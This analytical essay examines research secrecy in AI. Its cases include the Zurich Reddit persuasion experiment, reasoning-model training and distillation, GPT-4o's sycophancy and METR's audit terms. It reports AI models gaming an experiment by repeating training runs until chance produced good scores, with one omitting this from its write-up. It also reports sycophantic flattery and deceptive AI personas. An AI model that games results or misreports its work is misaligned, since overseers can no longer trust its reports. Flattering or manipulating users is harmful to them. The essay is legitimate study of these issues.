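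The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three versions of the system, assigned to posts at random. One received only the post. Another also received guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model made from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third used a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the text for harmful content before it was posted.

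The personalized replies earned deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the imitative ones 9%, compared with about 3% for human comments. The ranking of the three versions fits Hackenburg and colleagues' results well. Imitation did poorly again, and personal data made no detectable difference. If the groups were equal in size, the gap between personalized and generic replies is about two deltas.

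The comparison with humans is weaker. The team discarded posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. If people are more likely to delete a post after an argument that failed to persuade them, the success rates are too high relative to the human figure, unless that figure went through the same filter. The human average also includes hasty, low-effort comments. And a delta is a public gesture in a forum built around awarding them, so it doesn't establish a lasting change of mind.

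The forum's users had not consented to the experiment, but the instructions to the profiling model stated that they had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A university ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later said that the lead researcher had left before the experiment started and that the researchers were responsible, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

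In Horizons' *Point of view*, the bioethicist Samia Hurst accepted that researchers may study people without their consent if the risk is low, no other method could answer the question and the knowledge is worth it. Researchers must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. They also need permission from whoever runs the community. The Zurich team contacted the moderators only after the experiment.

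### What non-publication achieved

The moderators asked the university to block publication. The university replied that it had no power to do so, and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. Reddit then said it would make formal legal demands. The researchers apologised, took the draft offline and decided not to publish.

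The moderators mainly feared that publication would encourage more experiments of this kind, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. That is a reason to deny researchers the reward of a paper whether or not the results would help propagandists. The researchers argued that the findings would help platforms defend themselves, which did not address the moderators' concern.

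Non-publication did almost nothing to keep the method from propagandists. Retraction Watch had downloaded the draft and kept a copy online, including the diagram of all six steps. Less than three months later, Hackenburg and colleagues published a more detailed recipe, tested on people who had agreed to take part.

Withholding the research did reduce scrutiny. The draft is a short summary, and its most striking claim, that AI was three to six times as persuasive as humans, now circulates without the full analysis that reviewers would have demanded. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an outside study, analyses 1,532 comments from the experiment to see how the accounts used invented identities and other tactics. This analysis can show how the AI argued, but checking the success rates properly would probably require the team's own records, including those of the discarded posts.

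Disclosing the experiment itself helped the platform. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, Reddit said it had already identified most of the accounts but improved its detection tools afterwards. Users had been worse at detection, and the draft reports that none of them ever suggested that AI had written the comments.

### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

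OpenAI had used the same forum more considerately. It copied posts, had its models write replies in private and asked testers to compare them with people's replies. In January 2025 it reported that its o3-mini model argued better than roughly 80 to 90% of human commenters. Persuasion was then one of four dangers the company tracked under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the abilities it must test for and guard against before releasing a model.

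In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself met the test. OpenAI would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

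The announcement does not explain which criterion persuasion fails. Measurability is unlikely to be the one, since Hackenburg and colleagues were able to measure persuasion. The last criterion is the most likely, because opinions change slowly and can change back. The evidence partly supports this, since more than half of GPT-4o's effect had gone within a month, but a vote cast the day after a conversation still counts after the effect fades.

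Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had founded an organisation to detect political deepfakes, told *Fortune* that OpenAI's downgrade was a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology policy, said it ignored people to whom persuasion could be especially dangerous, such as children and those living under authoritarian governments. OpenAI's alternatives also leave a practical gap, because its ban on political campaigning applies only to its customers and doesn't cover a campaign that runs an open model on its own computers.

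The change reduced what OpenAI publishes. Its report on the o3 and o4-mini models, released the following day, gave results for the three remaining categories and none for persuasion. OpenAI still publishes useful accounts of the influence operations it finds and bans, but these concern what outsiders do with the models. Auditors could have used persuasion scores to follow the trend from one release to the next, and a propagandist learns almost nothing from a score that puts a model above 80% of human commenters. OpenAI did not present the decision as withholding research, but it had the same effect in this respect.

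### What outsiders can test for themselves

Auditors can measure some of this without any help. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) counted how often commercial models tried to persuade a user of a position when asked to. The positions included harmless ones and extreme ones, such as support for terrorism. The researchers, several of whom work at the safety organisation FAR.AI, needed only ordinary customer access.

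On the plainly harmful subjects, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion less than 10% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, up from 35% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the team removed two sentences that might have encouraged compliance, Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75% of the time. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro now have successors, so these figures describe early 2026.

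The tests also found that Gemini 3 Pro attempted harmful persuasion about 90% of the time when set to reason briefly before answering, and about 25% of the time with longer reasoning, a difference Google's customers would want to know about. Changing this setting made no difference to the other two models. Someone with the training records might be able to explain this, but the outside team could only report it. The team also could not retest some earlier versions of Gemini because Google had withdrawn them.

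Counting a model's attempts to persuade doesn't measure how often they succeed, and nobody can ethically test whether a model talks real people into terrorism. Google tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people and said it saw no evidence of greater success than before. Kowal and colleagues disagreed with that emphasis. In Google's published chart, the odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled on average, but there were so few data points that the increase could have been chance. They could make this criticism only because Google had published its findings with error bars.

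Secrecy about training does little to delay the discovery of harmful behaviour in a model that anyone can query. It would delay discovery longer if a company made its chatbot persuasive only for certain users or on certain subjects, because test accounts might never encounter the persuasive behaviour.

### Do influence campaigns use these methods?

Known influence campaigns use AI mostly to produce more material and run more accounts. Morgan Wack and colleagues reported in 2025 that a Russia-linked website published more articles, on a wider range of subjects, after it began using OpenAI's GPT-3, and that readers found the articles as persuasive as before. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas and to decide when each should comment on, like or share other people's posts. None of its content went viral. That June, OpenAI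 reported on a batch of operations it had banned, and its investigator Ben Nimmo said AI had not generally brought them more engagement.

None of these accounts describes a campaign that trained a reward model on people's changed opinions or otherwise copied a published persuasion experiment. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can get the technology. Hackenburg and colleagues' recipe had been public for 16 months when he wrote that.

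The most likely explanation is that people rarely sit through the kind of conversation that changes minds. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly warns that real-world influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. In the best test so far, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on a particular economic policy whenever the policy came up naturally. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, but outside a paid study they could have left the conversation.

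This is reassuring about outsiders, but a successful campaign might leave no trace, particularly now that few researchers can afford to collect posts in bulk. The Zurich accounts drew no public suspicion in four months, even though their operators wanted to be found out eventually.

The other reservation is that stealth persuasion needs a chatbot people already talk to every day, which an AI company has and a propagandist doesn't. If Kalla's estimate carried over to a chatbot with 100 million users, a shift of 1 percentage point would be a million people. Withholding persuasion research would not stop the company that runs the chatbot, and would make it harder for others to recognise what it was doing.

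The two teams' results came out within three months of each other, so suppose that withholding a persuasion recipe delays newcomers by three months instead of the 24 assumed earlier. If the groups that already have the recipe would cause only 10% of the harm, withholding is still worthwhile on the other assumptions, since it prevents 2.7 months' worth of harm and prolongs 0.6. Once those groups' share passes a third, withholding prolongs more harm than it prevents. A tenth sounds about right if the main concern is scammers and foreign agencies, but the share could easily be more than a third if the concern is the owners of popular chatbots.

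## Does secrecy about reinforcement learning slow rivals or hinder evaluators?

The owners of popular chatbots shape them largely through reinforcement learning but publish little about it. Their choice of objective matters a great deal, since rewarding correct answers can teach a model to reason and rewarding answers that please people may teach it to flatter.

Secrecy about reinforcement learning affects rivals, who want the method so they can build an equally good model. It also affects evaluators, who test models for dangerous or unwanted behaviour and have a better idea of what to look for if they know what a company rewarded.

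### What OpenAI kept secret about o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says that a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" taught o1 to use its chain of thought well, meaning the text a model writes for itself as it works. OpenAI also published charts showing that o1 improved with more training and more time to think. It did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or how it scored attempts.

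OpenAI also hid o1's raw chain of thought, although it charged customers for all of it. Willison quotes the company's reasons in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI wanted to be able to check the model's unaltered reasoning for signs of user manipulation, and did not want to show users reasoning that it had not trained to follow its rules. It also listed "competitive advantage". A rival that could read the reasoning could train its own model on it, a practice called distillation.

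This secrecy affected outside testers almost immediately. When people tried to make o1 reveal its reasoning, OpenAI emailed some of them to warn that they could lose access. Marco Figueroa, who managed a Mozilla programme that pays people to find flaws in AI models, complained that the warning hindered his safety testing, Ars Technica reported that month.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Anyone could download the model, and DeepSeek's paper explained how it had trained it. The central procedure has four steps:

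1. The model receives a question whose answer a program can check, such as a maths problem or a coding exercise.
2. It writes a group of separate attempts, each with its own reasoning and final answer.
3. The program gives each attempt 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write like the attempts that scored above the group's average, and less likely to write like the others.

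The size and direction of each adjustment depend on a number called the advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question and gets two right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that question. A developer therefore needs a large supply of questions that its model can answer some of the time, and the formula doesn't help it find them.

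In DeepSeek's first experiment, this procedure alone raised a model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 71.0%. That model's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek first gave R1 some well-written examples to imitate. DeepSeek did not need a reward model to judge the maths, whereas the persuasion researchers had to collect tens of thousands of conversations to build theirs.

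DeepSeek published the formula in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. Other laboratories probably lacked the confidence to spend heavily on such a simple approach, and OpenAI's charts gave them that confidence, much as Bostrom's account of information hazards would predict.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that several laboratories followed OpenAI's o1 within months, some using several times less computing power. DeepSeek and Alibaba previewed reasoning models in November 2024 and Google did so in December, all before the R1 paper existed for them to copy. OpenAI's secrecy therefore held up well-funded rivals for between ten weeks and four months after it announced o1. Its total lead was longer, because it must have had the method for some time before the announcement.

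Smaller groups gained more from R1's publication. Many outside researchers had guessed that o1 searched through a tree of partial solutions, or relied on a reward model that scored every step. DeepSeek reported that it had tried both approaches with little success, so others knew what to skip. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had reproduced the basic effect on a number puzzle, using a small model and less than $30 of computing.

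DeepSeek did not release R1's training data or code, and Hugging Face started a public project to rebuild them. But evaluators could read R1's reasoning. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic planted hints in test questions and checked whether models that used the hints mentioned them in their reasoning. R1 did so 39% of the time, and Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Researchers outside OpenAI could not have run the same test on o1.

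R1 also had weak safeguards. Researchers at Cisco reported that it complied with all 50 of the harmful requests they tried. This is a fair argument against releasing such a model for download, but it only weakly supports OpenAI's secrecy about o1, because that secrecy had failed to prevent R1.

### The gap between open and closed models in 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long OpenAI and its closest competitors stay ahead of models that anyone can download. For each downloadable model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well on a combined index of tests.

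| Downloadable model | Released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The 130 days for R1 run from OpenAI's announcement of o1 to R1's release. On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A closed model had first reached the same score 93 days earlier, which is the table's 64 days plus the 29 days since Kimi's release. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lead is probably longer.

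The gap is wider in some of the areas where misuse is most worrying. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the leading downloadable model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well on cyber tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Test scores can also make an imitator look more capable than it is. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but they contrast R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which they consider capable of many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for.

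These lags reflect differences in money, staff and computing power, and what developers learn from one another's models, as well as any effect of secrecy. At most, they suggest that withholding a training method has delayed the spread of a capability by months, and rarely by as much as a year.

### Why copying does not close a tenfold gap

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI asked whether a laboratory with a tenth of a leader's computing power could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods or training on the leader's outputs.

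A more efficient training method narrows the gap between two laboratories only if it helps the smaller one more. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and the follower has 10. If both adopt a method that doubles what each unit achieves, they have the equivalent of 200 and 20, so the leader is still ten times ahead. Large laboratories can also learn from smaller ones, for example by reading DeepSeek's papers and hiring its researchers. The laboratories with the most computing power also tend to make the biggest discoveries, partly because testing whether a method works at scale is expensive.

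Copying takes time even when the follower knows exactly what to do, because it has to train a new model. That might take three months, and the leader improves in the meantime. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu were spending more on experiments than on their final training runs. If they could have copied everything they needed, most of those experiments would have been unnecessary.

In an earlier case, DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in late 2020 but published only an outline of the method until July 2021. By then a small academic team had used the outline to build RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half the computing power. Seven months of partial secrecy did not stop a capable team from getting close, though the full paper would clearly have helped it.

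Training on the leader's outputs is different because it mainly benefits the follower. DeepSeek showed how well it works by training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's reasoning. It also tried reinforcement learning directly on one of the same small models, without using R1's outputs.

| Model | How it learned to reason | AIME (maths) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
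| R1 | Mainly reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | R1's outputs | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | R1's outputs | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | R1's outputs | 28.9% | 33.8% |

For a developer with a small model, R1's outputs were more useful than its method. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs did better at maths than a model more than four times its size trained with the method alone. This helps to explain why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning as well as its algorithm. In January 2025, researchers at Stanford and other institutions used 1,000 pieces of visible reasoning from a Gemini model to train a strong maths model in 26 minutes on 16 chips. That May, Google also began showing users summaries of Gemini's reasoning instead of the full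 text.

Companies can still distil final answers. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that these could have supplied 100 billion tokens (pieces of words), compared with about 4 billion in the examples DeepSeek used to distil R1.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make a follower several times more efficient, but admits that the evidence is patchy. If the gain is fourfold, the follower with 10 units now has the equivalent of 40, much closer to the leader's 100 but still short of it. Very small models cannot learn everything a large one can do, and distilled models sometimes do well on familiar tests but worse elsewhere. A follower also usually has to run its own reinforcement learning to get reliable reasoning across many kinds of task, and the leader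 can always keep its best model private.

R1 looks like an exception to this analysis. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is little more than a guess. Reasoning models were an unusually large advance, so early adopters gained a great deal at once. Most new methods save much less computing power.

The compute gap protects a company's lead better than it protects the public. A laboratory that wants the best model in the world must catch up with rivals that keep improving, but someone who wants help breaking into computers needs only a model that is good enough. Once downloadable models reach that level, further progress by the leaders does not protect victims. The relevant delay for misuse is therefore the time a follower takes to reach a fixed level of ability, which is two to seven months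 according to the 2026 figures.

### A method that two AI models did not rediscover

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment which suggests that rivals will not always quickly work out what a laboratory withholds, whereas the story of o1 might imply that they will. The experiment tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published but that the models had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), improves a model by having it teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

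OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access. Sol's best method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training considerably, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared results after equal training time and left out improvements that broke the task's rules. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

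Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's final write-up did not mention the reruns.

This is some evidence for withholding, because a method that is hard to rediscover could stay secret much longer than the few months OpenAI got from hiding o1's. The same evidence also weakens, at least for now, the argument that AI researchers will make secrecy pointless by rediscovering everything.

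But the experiment covers only one method and two models, both of which now have successors. Sol and Fable 5 also had less information than OpenAI's rivals did in 2024. Nobody had told the two models which general approach would work, while DeepSeek and Google had seen OpenAI announce that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought produced a much better model. The experiment did not test human research teams, which are the usual imitators.

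Owen and Bye then gave other models an easier version of the task. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and showed signs of remembering it. Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the method without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. None of the models matched the original, including Fable 5, which had the paper's full text in a further test.

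A secret method may be hard to rediscover, but publishing it may not be enough to let an imitator use it. Someone relying on an AI model to do the engineering would have gained less from the SDPO paper than its openness might suggest. Both findings mean that withholding makes less difference to that person. A skilled team would probably gain much more from the paper, so secrecy would delay that team more.

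### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) says the company introduced stricter internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers to stop competitors from benefiting. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

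The reported reasons were commercial and did not include misuse. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis later gave a similar explanation in an interview with Albergotti (2026), *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. He said that commercial pressure meant companies could no longer share some work so openly, which was "a shame on the one hand" but understandable. He also thought it might be good if AI developed more slowly. But he was talking about memory chip shortages as well as secrecy, and welcoming a delay afterwards does not show that a company planned it for safety.

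An embargo delays rivals until it ends or they find the method themselves, whichever comes first. Had OpenAI placed a six-month embargo on o1's method, DeepSeek would have published a comparable one after four months. An embargo might delay rivals for the full six months if the method is as hard to find independently as SDPO appears to be.

Staff who leave can also take methods with them. Albergotti asked people at leading laboratories how secrecy affected progress, and they tended to say it didn't, because researchers changed employers so often that the work might as well be public. Data reported by Nolan make this plausible. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three direct competitors: Anthropic (25%), Meta (21%) and OpenAI (14%).

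The embargo may have encouraged some of these departures. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some researchers left directly because of the publishing restrictions, since scientists build their careers on publications. But current and former employees told Nolan about better pay elsewhere, low morale and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is hard to know how much the embargo contributed.

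Hassabis and the laboratory staff may both be right about secrecy. A company that can hire a DeepMind researcher loses little when DeepMind stops publishing, but a university that cannot match the salary has no other way to learn what the papers would have contained. As with platform data, the restriction most affects the people least able to pay for another way to get the information.

DeepMind reportedly withheld more than research on methods. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers said the lab had held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. ITdaily adds that managers blocked some papers on flaws in other companies' systems for fear of seeming hostile. A person close to DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that the lab did not block papers on security flaws,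 and that it gave the affected company time to fix the flaws before publishing.

If the researchers' account is right, losing these papers does the most damage. A finding that Gemini does badly on some task would hardly help a competitor build a better model, though it would help the competitor sell its own. Customers and evaluators would learn from it where Gemini fails. After a six-month delay, many such findings would describe models that the company had already replaced.

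### When ChatGPT began to flatter its users

An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, reached all users on 25 April 2025. The new version showed sycophancy, a tendency to please, and agreed with people far too readily. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, complained that it called users "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

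OpenAI decided within three days to withdraw the update. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users. The software developer Simon Willison called this explanation "relatively thin" and much preferred the detailed account OpenAI published on 2 May (Willison (2025) links to his criticism and the new post).

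The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), revealed that the update had added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The effect resembles the change of order in Ana's feed. Suppose she asks ChatGPT about a weak business plan, and the total reward is the main reward plus a weight times the chance of a thumbs-up. The numbers here are invented:

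| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a thumbs-up | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total if the thumbs-up weight is 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Total if the thumbs-up weight is 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.14 |

Each reward looks sensible alone, but combining them with a weight above 0.5 makes training favour flattery. OpenAI's account gives no weights, so outsiders still cannot tell how far past the threshold the real system went, or how much the thumbs-up data contributed compared with the other changes.

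Users discovered the flattery without any of this information. They could not have discovered why it happened, or that some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The automated test results looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns and later called this "the wrong call".

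Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, was interested to learn that OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up data for the first time. He considered any use of such data risky. Researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, so an evaluator who knew about the new reward would have had an obvious reason to test the model for flattery. But OpenAI conceded that it had said little in its release notes about what had changed.

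Disclosure might still not have prevented the launch. OpenAI's staff knew about the reward and had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but did not test for it. Secrecy almost certainly delayed detection by no more than a few days, because the flattery was blatant and many people were using the product. A reward that made the model slightly more likely to agree with lonely users late at night could go unnoticed for far longer, so knowing the reward would matter much more.

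OpenAI seems to have prevented little or no harm by keeping the new reward secret before 2 May. Any company with a thumbs-up button could think of using the data it collects, and a competitor that read OpenAI's explanation would mainly learn to be careful with that data. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, treat behaviour problems as a reason to delay a launch, and describe known limitations when it announces an update.

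### What companies let METR publish

OpenAI explained its sycophancy problem voluntarily, after a public embarrassment. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried a more regular arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot assessment of the risks from AI systems they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sets out the terms of disclosure unusually frankly.

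The companies answered a questionnaire and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought that customers don't see. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could release. In May, METR published a joint report on all four. The companies had no right to approve it, though they received a draft a week early and METR made small changes in response to their comments.

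That was more independence than METR usually had. A month later, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI under a standard confidentiality agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

The pilot's terms still left the companies considerable control. Each could redact any non-public information about itself or have METR make it anonymous. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that this was a matter of judgement. It stated that the companies had removed nothing important to those conclusions apart from the exceptions marked in the text, but the redactions removed some interesting supporting details without notice to the reader.

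Each company could also leave the pilot silently at any time before approving the release of its information. Readers cannot tell from the published terms whether a company withdrew or never joined. This creates a selection problem, because a company with bad results has the most reason to leave. METR presumably had to offer something like this to get four competitors to take part.

METR also acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with the companies influenced which redactions it contested. It said it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but its report omitted some of the most uncomfortable material and would have been little help to a customer choosing between two models.

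### Questions METR could not ask

Ajeya Cotra, who ran the pilot at METR, thinks the questionnaire was a more basic limitation than the redactions. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) explains that METR had to decide in advance what argument it wanted to make about risk, then write questions that were obviously relevant to it. For instance, METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form other than readable English, and all four companies said no. But METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail.

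The sycophancy case shows why evaluators want to ask open questions like that one, which might have seemed unreasonable because METR could not say beforehand what it expected to find. Before April 2025, an outsider would have had little reason to ask OpenAI specifically about thumbs-up data. But a description of the whole training process would have mentioned the data in passing, and somebody like Lowe might have noticed.

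The answers METR did get went through each company's lawyers and communications staff. For months, only a small group at METR could see everything the companies had provided. Once the redactions were finished and Cotra could discuss the material with more colleagues, they raised many considerations the small group had missed. Confidentiality had limited how many people could think about the problem as well as how much they could publish.

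Cotra would prefer total research transparency, as proposed by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI. The proposal is part of the group's *Plan A*, in which the United States and China jointly regulate the most advanced AI. Roughly, everyone can see anything that any AI researcher can see, including training code, model designs and experimental results. Anyone can also run any experiment that a company's own researchers can run. The trained models stay secure, so even the researchers can't copy them, and customers' data stays private.

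Under full transparency, outside scientists would not have to guess in advance which facts will prove important, and could discuss what they found with anyone. People could easily check whether a company was following a rule. Cotra expects researchers at competing companies to be especially good critics, because they have the expertise and a reason to object when a rival cuts corners. They would also have a reason to exaggerate, but others could check their complaints. She adds that a company would find it much harder to train a model with a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve somebody's interests against those of its users.

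Cotra acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable trade secrets, and that the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. She thinks a more limited system based on outside auditors is much more likely, and her job at METR is to build a prototype of one.

If Epoch AI is right about computing power, the companies would lose somewhat less by publishing their training methods than it might seem. A rival with a tenth of the chips would still be far behind after reading every training recipe. The companies would lose the most to laboratories of similar size, because a better method can decide which of them leads.

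Publishing every experiment would also risk misuse, because some experiments involve persuasion or models that help people attack computers or make weapons. Securing a model's weights would stop someone from copying that model, but not from applying its published recipe to a downloadable one. The arms-control agreement in *Plan A* might restrict this by regulating who can train powerful models. Without such an agreement, the case for publishing everything is much weaker than the case for publishing what a company rewards its models for.

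A list of reward signals, with a note whenever one changes, would have alerted evaluators to the thumbs-up data when the April update launched. DeepSeek would have learned almost nothing from the list about how to build o1. Companies may object that even a list reveals their priorities. A vague entry such as "user satisfaction" would satisfy the rule without informing anybody, so evaluators would need the right to ask what an entry meant and to see enough of the training to check the answer.

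## Can auditors get access that the public does not?

Vetted access gives approved people information under conditions, without releasing it to the public. In the earlier model, it should delay newcomers almost as long as full secrecy does (L) while shortening the time before outsiders detect harm (D). Whether it does depends on who picks the auditors, how much they see and who decides what they can publish.

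### Asking a platform for its internal data

Researchers who want a platform's internal data have to use Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act, because Article 40(12), which X broke, covers only public data. Suppose Maria, a sociologist at a university in Hamburg, wants to know whether the company behind Ana's feed ever tested a lower reply weight, and what happened to the taunts when it did. The company has its European headquarters in Dublin.

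1. Maria applies, naming the data she wants and the systemic risk in the EU that she will study. She must belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the work, disclose her funding and promise to publish her results free of charge. She also needs a data management plan, an assessment of the risks to users' privacy, and security that meets an international standard.
2. Every EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The German one can give a first opinion on Maria's application, but the Irish one decides, because the company is based in Ireland.
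3. If the Irish coordinator approves, it sends the company a reasoned request, a legal demand that sets out the data, the conditions and the deadline.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that giving access would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative, and the coordinator then decides.
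5. Maria gets access under the conditions in the request. For sensitive data, she may have to work on a secure system and take away only her results.

The company doesn't choose Maria and has no right to approve her paper. It also can't refuse her data because the answer would embarrass it. But it could call almost any weight or experiment a trade secret. According to the law's preamble, commercial interests should not lead to companies refusing data the research needs, so a coordinator would have some basis for rejecting that claim.

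Maria also has to know what to ask for, a difficulty METR had with its questionnaire for AI companies. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, his notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS, that these remain superficial. Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that the law never defines "data", so platforms can interpret it as aggregated, anonymised datasets that they have defined in advance. The Commission's detailed rules do mention A/B test results, so Maria's request should qualify, but she might have more trouble getting a memo in which staff explained why they kept the weight.

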